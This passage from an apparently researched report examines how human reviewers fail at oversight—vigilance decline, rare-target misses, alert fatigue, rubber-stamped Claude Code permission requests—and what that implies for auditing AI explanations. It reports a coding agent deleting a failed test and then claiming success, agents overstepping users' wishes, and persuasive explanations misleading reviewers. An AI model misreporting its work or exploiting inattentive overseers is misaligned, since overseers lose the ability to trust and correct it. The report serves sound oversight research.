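| Mammograms | 27 | +15* | +8* |
| Mammograms | 50 | −7 | +7 |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | −1 | +27* |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8* | +5 |
| Chest CT scans | 100 | −41* | +3 |

Specificity rose in every study, as it did in the screening programmes, although not always significantly. In the CT study, each scan consisted of 20 images, which the computer scrolled through at a fixed speed, so readers could not spend more time on a doubtful image or less on an easy one. Among scans that contained a nodule, the share that readers gave the lowest possible score rose from 10% in the first 25 cases to 41% in the last 25. It seems more likely that readers had stopped noticing the nodules than that they had only adopted a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold alone would be unlikely to cause such a large loss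 of sensitivity with so little gain in specificity, unless there were hardly any false alarms to begin with.

None of the six studies was designed to measure changes over a session, and the re-analysis did not correct for running many tests. Between 41% and 76% of the studies' cases were abnormal, compared with less than 1% of women in English screening, and a missed finding could not harm a patient. Even so, the worst decline occurred in the study whose conditions were most like Mackworth's, where readers did not control the pace.

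Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study that supports the same conclusion. Some baggage screeners worked their usual 20 minutes, while others worked for up to an hour but could stop when they liked. The two groups detected simulated weapons and explosives equally well. Signs of a decline with time appeared only when bags came through at a high rate.

### Reading faster than one would choose

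Readers in both screening programmes sped up without being asked, with at most a small loss of detection. This does not show that a manager could ask for the same speed without doing harm.

In a pilot experiment published in 2015, five radiologists each reported on 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal pace and on another 12, of similar difficulty, at twice that pace. They had major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster pace. With only 60 cases at each speed, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20% at normal speed and from 17% to 39% at double speed. The experiment provides decent evidence that forcing radiologists to read faster increases major misses, but very little evidence of how much.

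Studies of ordinary practice find weaker links between speed and accuracy. *Computed tomographic colonography*, which covers 4,862 bowel scans, found that radiologists who spent 16% more time on scans they judged normal had a polyp detection rate only 1% higher. A small study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* found no significant difference in reading time between scans with errors and scans without. CT scans with errors took an average of 25.8 minutes to read, compared with 25.0 minutes for those without.

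These comparisons could easily miss harm from rushing. Difficult scans take longer and also produce more errors, so an error may follow a long reading even if more time would have prevented it. Radiologists who are naturally quick may also be very good. The experiment avoided both problems by comparing each radiologist with themselves on similar scans, so although it was small, it is more direct evidence of what would happen under a quota.

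The English timings suggest why chosen and forced speed might differ. The median case took 36 seconds but the mean was 69, so readers dealt with most cases quickly and spent far longer on a few. A reader who chooses to speed up can save time on the easy cases, but one who is told to halve the total time will probably have to spend less on the difficult cases, where the extra minutes helped.

### Which of these conditions an auditor would have

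No experiment has shown which factors protect screening readers from the decline Mackworth found. The most likely are control over their own pace and breaks, images that stay in view, long experience, regular feedback and the knowledge that a missed cancer could kill someone. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think their findings probably extend to other self-paced work in radiology and pathology, but warn against assuming they hold elsewhere.

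An auditor of AI explanations would normally have some of these advantages. The text stays on the screen, the auditor decides when to move on, and in an audit before a model's release, missing a problem can have serious consequences. But a deadline can take away the auditor's control over the pace. If METR's investigators at OpenAI had tried to read every transcript themselves, an eight-hour day would have left them less than seven minutes for each.

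Experience and feedback are harder for auditors to get. English screening readers must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, take an annual test and compare their results with their peers'. When they recall a woman, further tests usually show whether she had cancer, and their centres review cancers found between screenings. An auditor who flags an explanation as deceptive may never find out whether the model was deceiving anyone, and is even less likely to hear about a problem they missed. Auditors would also struggle to match the screening readers' volume, because reading 5,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would take about 1,300 hours, or 33 full working weeks, not counting any internal explanations.

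Screening results are an uncertain guide to auditing because text differs from an X-ray. An auditor cannot tell from a quarter-second glance that something is wrong on page nine. A radiologist who searches for less time has still seen the whole image, but an auditor who skims may miss the one sentence that mattered. In the two hours that a mammogram reader in England needs for 200 mammograms, a person reading at average speed would get through fewer than eight 5,000-token answers. Screening studies therefore measure stamina over hundreds of quick decisions, whereas an auditor needs it for a handful of long ones, with far more to hold in memory during each.

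On this evidence, a fixed 30-minute limit on audit sessions would have little justification, because the limit comes from tasks where signals vanish and the watcher can't control the pace. A daily quota that forces auditors to read faster than they would choose is more worrying. Auditors may still come to need stronger evidence before they flag an item as a session goes on. An organisation can check for this by putting items in random order and recording when each flag is raised. If flags become rarer towards the end of sessions, the reviewers have changed rather than the material. To learn whether the missing flags were false alarms or real problems, the organisation would need items whose true status it already knew.

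## Why rare problems are missed more often

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. It is probably a bigger problem for auditors than long hours, because most items in an audit queue are harmless.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner described the effect in *Nature* in 2005. They asked volunteers with no screening experience to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, made to resemble X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. False alarms were negligible. Each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, so unlike Mackworth's observers, the volunteers couldn't miss a target just by looking away for a moment.

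### The same mammograms, read twice

Experts are much harder to test. North American screening finds three or four cancers per thousand women, so a radiologist in an experiment would have to read thousands of mammograms to see even a handful. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) avoided this problem by inserting 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary work over nine months. They added the cases slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists read about eight of the test cases each, and none reported noticing that a case was out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study.

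The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| d' | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs of cancer were visible. The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The gap in d' is also small enough to be due to chance, since the clinic figures come from only 50 cases of each kind.

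The main weakness of the study is that the setting changed along with the prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. But a false alarm in the laboratory doesn't send a healthy woman for more tests, which could be enough to make radiologists quicker to flag cases there. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite evidence that radiologists' performance in experiments is a poor guide to their performance at work. Changing only the prevalence would be very hard, because radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their screening patients had cancer.

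Wolfe has suggested, in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, that about half of the cancers missed in screening might be missed because cancer is rare. This is a rough guess extrapolated from a single comparison on deliberately chosen cases.

### Stopping sooner and wanting more evidence

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) presents the usual explanation, the *multiple-decision model*, which the English screening researchers borrowed. Under this model, an auditor would check odd passages one by one against their decision threshold, and would pass the transcript once they reached a second limit, the *quitting threshold*, where reading further no longer seems worth the time.

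When problems are rare, auditors want more evidence before flagging one, so they sometimes read the incriminating sentence and explain it away. They also give up sooner and miss other problems because they never reach the incriminating sentence.

Wolfe and Van Wert found that people answered "absent" faster when targets were rare, but did not find targets any faster. Participants' ability to tell targets from non-targets (d') did not change. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects per display as targets become rarer, which supports the idea that they quit early. When nearly every display contains a target, people become more willing to report one, so they miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms.

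*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's threshold for reporting a target was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, and the shift was larger when the gap in prevalence was larger. There was no reliable change in d', which measures how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but the figure of 1.8 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

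d' is less certain to hold steady for someone reading long texts. Suppose each problem is confined to one sentence that could be anywhere in the transcript, and the auditor in the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and 10% false alarms, starts reading only half of each transcript. Sensitivity would drop to roughly 40% and false alarms to about 5%, lowering d' from 2.1 to 1.4. Early quitting would then look like a loss of ability, and no change in the decision threshold could make up for the unread half.

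Both thresholds depend on how often the reader expects to find something, so an organisation could in principle correct them by changing the mix of items. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including a second searcher and forced slower responses. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It added bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told after each answer whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) got a similar benefit by scattering known targets through the task, which they attribute mainly to people coming to expect targets more often. This is one argument for planting known problems in an audit queue.

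Retraining auditors to recognise deceptive explanations should raise their d', letting them catch more problems at any prevalence for the same rate of false alarms. But rarity would still push their thresholds in the same direction. Telling people to be careful is not enough either. Wolfe thinks we have little voluntary control over the effect, and volunteers in one experiment missed 31% of rare targets after the researchers had warned them not to answer "absent" automatically.

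### Slips of the finger and other objections

The best-known objection to the idea that people miss rare targets more often comes from *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007). Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the rare target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. Their 20 volunteers looked for tools among up to 18 everyday objects, over 1,400 trials that averaged less than three seconds each. Half of the volunteers could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

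| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group had missed 27% of the rarest targets before making corrections, about the same share as the first group. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that most of the extra misses were errors of action rather than perception.

Slips explain Fleck and Mitroff's own results well, but they don't explain every miss. In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves. Slips are also unlikely to explain misses in slow, deliberate work. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. An auditor who has spent 20 minutes on a transcript will seldom pass it by pressing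 the wrong key.

Fleck and Mitroff also cite a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. This result conflicts with the clinic experiment less than it seems to, because Gur and colleagues used a measure of accuracy that, like d', leaves out the decision threshold. A reader could miss many more cancers and still get the same score. Evans and colleagues note that when Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, as they would if the threshold had changed.

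Experts may have some protection, because a radiologist's first glance can direct them to the important areas before they stop searching. But there is little sign of this in the size of the threshold shift, where Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports similar effects in specialists who read cervical smears and in newly trained airport screeners.

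A more serious doubt about whether this applies to auditors is that the threshold shift may depend on feedback. In the combined data, the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmed "absent" answers teaches people how rare the targets are. They also describe a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues in which novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. With feedback, both groups became less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but neither shifted significantly without it.

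Without feedback, people can even become more willing to flag items as problems become rarer. In experiments by Levari and colleagues (2018), people judged whether proposed scientific studies were unethical. As unethical proposals became rarer, they began to apply the label to more of the doubtful ones. Judging proposals is much closer to an auditor's work than looking for a hammer is, so an auditor who seldom learns the truth about an item might start flagging trivial things when serious ones are scarce. However, Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found the usual rise in misses, and radiologists in a clinic get only partial feedback. None of the displays in the combined data required reading prose, so the size of the effect in auditors, and possibly its direction, has yet to be measured.

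### How rare the problems are

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), published by the research organisation Transluce, gives a recent estimate of how common one problem is in AI transcripts. The study used a language model to judge whether AI coding agents had misrepresented their success in about 8,600 real sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. The judge found severe cases, meaning flagrant or consequential ones, in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection.

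The example queue, with 20 problems in 1,000 items, is realistic for this one kind of misconduct in the public collection. In 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work, the rate was 0.1%, or about four sessions, so a queue of the same size drawn from those sessions would contain about one such problem.

More serious problems, such as sabotage or a hidden goal, are probably rarer than false claims of success, but nobody knows their true rate because any count includes only the cases that a person or a monitor caught.

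How often each kind of problem occurs may matter as much as how often problems occur overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of trials from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for some of the gap. Auditors would have the same disadvantage, and could become good at spotting the exaggerated success reports they see every week but still overlook a form of sabotage they have never seen.

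### Test sets with too many problems

An organisation that tests its auditors will usually use a test set in which many of the items are bad, because a realistic one would need thousands of harmless items. The test will probably overestimate the auditors' sensitivity. Suppose they catch 88% of the problems in a test set that is half problems, as the radiologists did in the laboratory. Their employer would expect them to miss two or three of the 20 problems in the example queue. If their sensitivity fell to 70% in routine work, as in the clinic, they would miss six. A smaller share of their flags would also be correct, because problems are rarer in routine work.

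If rarity mainly moves the reviewer's threshold for flagging items, d' carries over from the test to routine work better than sensitivity does. Suppose a reviewer has 85% sensitivity and a 15% false alarm rate on the test set, which gives a d' of about 2.1. In routine work nearly every item is harmless, so the share of items the reviewer flags approximates the false alarm rate. If that rate is 7%, then z(hit rate) = 2.1 + z(7%) = 2.1 − 1.48 = 0.62, which is a sensitivity of 73%.

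Even this lower estimate assumes that auditors read routine transcripts as thoroughly as test items. If they stop sooner, d' also falls, and the true sensitivity is below 73%. The calculation is also least reliable for the most serious problems. Their prevalence is probably below 1%, and none of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined tested a prevalence that low.

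## What repeated false alarms and routine approvals do to attention

An organisation that wants to audit 10,000 explanations will probably run an automatic filter first and have people read only what it flags. Problems make up a larger share of the flagged items than of the whole queue, but when problems are rare, most flags are still false alarms. People who see one false alarm after another may stop reading flagged items carefully, which security staff call *alert fatigue*.

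### Why most flags are wrong

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a hypothetical small office whose computers log a million records a day. Two break-ins a day leave traces in about ten records each, or about 20 records in the million. If the detection software flags all of these but also flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds of them to be real, it could flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000.

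Axelsson used Bayes' theorem, which gives the positive predictive value as:

(prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate]

Here, "false alarm rate" means the share of harmless items that are flagged. Security papers often use the term for the share of alarms that are false, which is usually a much larger number. The table applies the formula to 10,000 explanations and a filter with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate.

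| | 2% prevalence | 0.2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 200 | 20 |
| Real problems flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Harmless items flagged | 490 | 499 |
| All flags | 670 | 517 |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 3.5% |

When problems become ten times rarer, the number of flags falls by less than a quarter, because most flags come from harmless items. Catching all 20 problems in the second queue would raise the share of flags that are real only from 3.5% to 3.9%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but for half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be as low as 1.8% in the first queue and 0.18% in the second.

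The filter also limits how many problems auditors can catch, because they review only what it flags. If the auditor in the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity, reads every flag, the filter and the auditor together catch 72% of the problems (90% × 80%), assuming their misses are unrelated. If alert fatigue halved the auditor's sensitivity, together they would catch 36%.

Axelsson expected something like this. He thought a security officer would learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were real, even when there were few enough to investigate. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on research in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false. By that standard, auditors would distrust the filter in both queues. Security analysts have worked with queues like these for years,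 so their experience is a reasonable test of the prediction.

### How security analysts cope

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks, and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Nearly half received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some worked at large organisations that received over 100,000 and had fewer than 20 analysts. Each analyst there would have more than 5,000 alerts a day to review, which leaves less than six seconds per alert in an eight-hour shift.

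A lead analyst put the share of false positives at 99%, but added that "we still have to look at them". Estimates varied a lot. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts, while another found 50 in every 200.

In most of these "false positives", the software had correctly found what it was looking for, but there was an innocent reason for it. Analysts distinguished these *benign triggers* from false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened. One customer sold a piece of furniture that the interviewee guessed was a fold-down "drop table". "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off, because a real attack would look the same.

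Audits of AI systems will also have benign triggers, such as the two conversations about designing evaluations that Anthropic's grader flagged for test awareness. A more accurate filter might still flag such conversations because the explanation does mention a test, so the auditor needs to know what the session was about to recognize them as benign.

A team that can't keep up with alerts on benign activity may silence them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that exclusions added to suppress false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exclusion is worse than an analyst skipping one alert on a busy day, because it hides every later alert that matches it.

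Alahmadi and colleagues used small samples recruited through senior managers, so their numbers apply only to the people they spoke to. Analysts in an earlier study they mention, by Kokulu and colleagues, did not consider false positives a significant problem. The two studies may disagree partly because analysts differ on whether a benign trigger counts as a false positive.

It is much less clear how many alerts analysts never open. Most figures come from surveys by companies that sell security software, and respondents can only estimate how many alerts they have skipped. Field studies more often measure how well analysts judge the alerts they do read. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. In 83% of cases, the employees correctly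 decided whether there was a real security problem, but they could seldom give a correct reason.

This is better than Axelsson's prediction would suggest, but the employees knew that a researcher was waiting for an answer, which is very different from facing the day's 3,000th alert alone. The 83% is also not a sensitivity, because it depends on the mix of alarms. The lack of correct reasons is a particular concern for auditing, because an analyst who has learned which alarms usually turn out to be nothing can do well without understanding them, but may fail when a new kind of problem looks like a familiar false alarm.

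### Getting used to warnings and losing trust in them

Alert fatigue can have two causes. *Habituation* is a weakening response to anything repeated, and it can happen even if every warning is correct. The *cry wolf effect* is a loss of trust caused by earlier warnings that were wrong. An organisation could reduce habituation by sending auditors fewer flags of any kind, but only more accurate flags would restore trust.

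Habituation to computer warnings is well documented. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a finding that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate.

The evidence for a cry wolf effect among security analysts is weaker. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked two groups of participants to decide whether simulated alarms were real. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), the experiment had 51 people judge 50 alarms each, of which 25 were real for one group (50% false) and only 7 for the other (86% false).

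The group with more false alarms took longer, and a smaller share of the alarms they called real were real. But sensitivity, where a cry wolf effect should have appeared, did not differ significantly between the groups. The lower share of correct reports is also what the base-rate calculation predicts for people whose judgement hasn't changed. Someone who accepts 80% of real alarms and 30% of false ones would be right in 73% of their reports in the group with fewer false alarms and 30% in the group with more.

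The experiment counts against the idea that a high share of false alarms quickly makes people miss real ones, but it doesn't rule out a cry wolf effect in real work. Fifty alarms is a very short queue for a security operations centre, and with only seven real alarms per person in the second group, one extra miss lowers a participant's sensitivity by 14 percentage points. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), an account of the same research, even suggests that false alarms can be useful because they teach analysts what normal activity looks like, though this suggestion rests partly on personal experience.

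### Alerts that nobody reads and alerts that people misread

In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's new detection software raised an alarm, and its security centre in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alert fatigue could explain this, and people often cite the case as an example of it, but the outcome would have been the same if someone in Minneapolis had read the alarm carefully and wrongly decided that it was harmless.

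*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about AI agents that work on people's files. In 105 of them, the user's review was part of the problem. In 80, the agent's actions had gone through automatically, for example because users had turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In 31, the request did not contain enough information for a good decision. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file. Some reports evidently involved both problems. Incident reports can't show how common either problem is, because nobody files a report when a careless approval does no harm.

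Sending people fewer requests would help with the first failure but not the second. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that an agent's action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Internal explanations have the same limitation, because an auditor has to check their details against the transcript.

### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which another model decides whether riskier actions can go ahead, the default for most individual and team subscribers. To justify the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an experiment on how well people had been making these decisions.

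A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to complete coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the request ran nothing dangerous. The testers did not know what the experiment was about.

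Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, reports that only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the check let through.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
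| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the check's would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed. That 5% represents six cases, which are too few to say precisely how much worse the testers did on the commands the check missed.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the check's performance stayed level. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless Anthropic randomly assigned the command's position, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been approving quickly from the start.

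Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, before they had seen many requests. Some may have brought a habit of approving requests from their ordinary work. Others may have read the command without recognising the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and shorter sessions would probably not have fixed the last two problems.

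### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93% in March 2026. Vonk reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in such a mode.

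A high approval rate doesn't show whether people are still reading what they approve. If 99% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that people's scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired of being asked.

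Combining the approval rate with the trial gives a rough estimate of how well the testers distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, as users do with requests in general, they would have been about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. That corresponds to a d' of 0.8, compared with 2.1 for the auditor in the earlier example. After 50 requests, the ratio would be 1.7 and d' about 0.2, barely better than guessing. These numbers are uncertain because the 3% comes from different people doing different work and may change over a session.

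People respond very differently to plans than to single commands. When Claude proposes a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they read what matters to them, and it probably is, but the rejection rates for plans and commands are not directly comparable. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, whereas a single command rarely gives them much to disagree with. A plan also arrives once, before the work starts, when the user is thinking about what they want. The contrast suggests that an auditor would pay more attention to one account of a whole session than to 50 separate explanations of it. It doesn't show that they would find more deception, because nobody planted a dangerous step in the plans.

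People who approve every request without reading it can still be paying attention to the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have decided that watching the work is a better use of their attention than answering each request.

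### How far the trial applies to auditors

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results when it announced the new default, so it had an interest in the automatic check doing well. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) nevertheless finds it easy to believe that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep a system safe. He also notes that the check would still have missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to attacks hidden in web pages and files.

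The planted commands may also have been easier for the check to catch than real ones. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what its user wanted, an earlier version of the check let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic acknowledges in its March article that for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

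An independent experiment found much better human performance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise a fictional assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of those the task required, for a d' of about 1.8.

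Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. In Yan's, 39% of the actions were unwanted, rather than just one request in a long session. The requests were also in plain language, and people spent less than two and a half minutes on all 18. The result is encouraging for auditors because it shows that ordinary people can judge short requests reasonably well when they understand them and problems are common. Auditors might understand the requests in their queue, but problems there would usually be rare.

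Yan's results also complicate the case for asking people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that asks a person for approval five times and another that asks hundreds of times, and argues that the second can be less safe because the person is approving everything by the end. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. If a selective system sent people 70% of dangerous actions and they stopped 17% of those, it would prevent about 12% of all dangerous actions. If a system sent people every action and they stopped 5% of the dangerous ones, it would prevent 5%.

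In Yan's experiment, however, one group set rules in advance that cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, and they were less careful. They approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The two percentages cover slightly different sets of actions, and Yan assigned some late recruits to the first group without randomising, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The sessions were also too short for much fatigue to build up. But an organisation shouldn't assume that sending auditors fewer flags will make them read more carefully.

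The low stakes in Anthropic's trial are harder to allow for. The testers were not protecting their own files, and refusing a command could only slow down the work they were paid to do. Results from real use point in the same direction. Vonk reports that among sessions flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the difference could come partly from the kinds of work they did in each.

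Auditors would have more reason to be careful than the testers did, because reading explanations is an auditor's main job. The testers were mainly trying to finish a coding task, and the permission requests interrupted them. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of an auditor's sensitivity, and probably too low. The fall from 17% to 5% is more relevant as a warning, although auditors read a few long items rather than dozens of one-line requests.

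An agent's explanations, unlike its commands, can also persuade a reviewer to make a bad decision. To prevent this, Anthropic gives its automatic check the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not what the agent writes about its own actions. Anthropic found that the check did worse on cases of overstepping when it was also given the agent's messages and tool outputs. Auditors of machine explanations can't exclude such text, because it is what they have to review.

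## What content moderation shows about short decisions under unclear rules

Content moderators decide whether posts on a social network break its rules. Unlike radiologists, they have no later test to show whether they were right, so it has been hard to tell how many mistakes they make, let alone how to prevent them. Auditors who have to label an explanation "deceptive" will often have the same problem.

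### Forty seconds per post

Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, wrote that about 15,000 people, most employed by outside contractors, then moderated Facebook and Instagram. Users and software reported more than three million items a day on Facebook alone. Christopher Gray, who joined a contractor in Dublin in 2017, had 30 to 60 seconds for each item and reviewed 600 to 800 in an eight-hour shift, or 1,000 when the queue backed up. Facebook said its contractors did not enforce quotas.

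Moderators applied detailed written rules. The ban on hate speech listed protected characteristics, such as race and religion, and prohibited comparisons, such as likening people to insects or bacteria. Quality auditors re-checked moderators' decisions and marked a decision wrong even if the moderator removed the right post but picked the wrong reason from a long menu. Facebook generally set a goal of 98% accuracy. Gray and a colleague say they lost their jobs because their scores slipped to the mid-90s.

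Yet Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, admitted in November 2018 that over a tenth of moderators' decisions were wrong, as Barrett notes. If quality auditors were scoring most moderators above 95%, they may have been making many of the same mistakes as the moderators. Moderators thought auditors also marked correct decisions as wrong. One in Florida estimated that he got two-thirds of his recorded errors overturned by disputing them.

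Software has since taken over much of this work. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). AI already did half of Meta's content review in June, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). People have kept a larger share of the work in contested categories, according to the EU figures for January to June 2025 in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

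| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

An audit queue could change in the same way if an automatic filter handled the obvious cases. Auditors would be left with the items that careful readers disagree about, and their measured accuracy could fall even if they read as well as before.

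### Why reversed appeals do not give an error rate

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users appeal against moderation decisions and requires the largest platforms to publish figures twice a year. Maynard added up the reports for the second half of 2025 in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. The European Commission puts the rate at 30% for the 165 million decisions that users had appealed since the law took effect.

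A platform can reverse a large share of appealed decisions and still make few errors, so these figures don't mean that TikTok gets nearly half of its decisions wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. If 40 of the 50 wronged users appeal, along with 60 of the other 950, and the platform judges every appeal correctly, it will reverse 40% of the appealed removals even though its error rate is 5%. TikTok's worldwide numbers are similar. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* lists 175.3 million videos removed in the last quarter of 2025 and 8.4 million reinstated, or 4.8%. That percentage isn't an error rate either, because it leaves out wrongly removed videos whose owners never complained and harmful videos that TikTok never removed.

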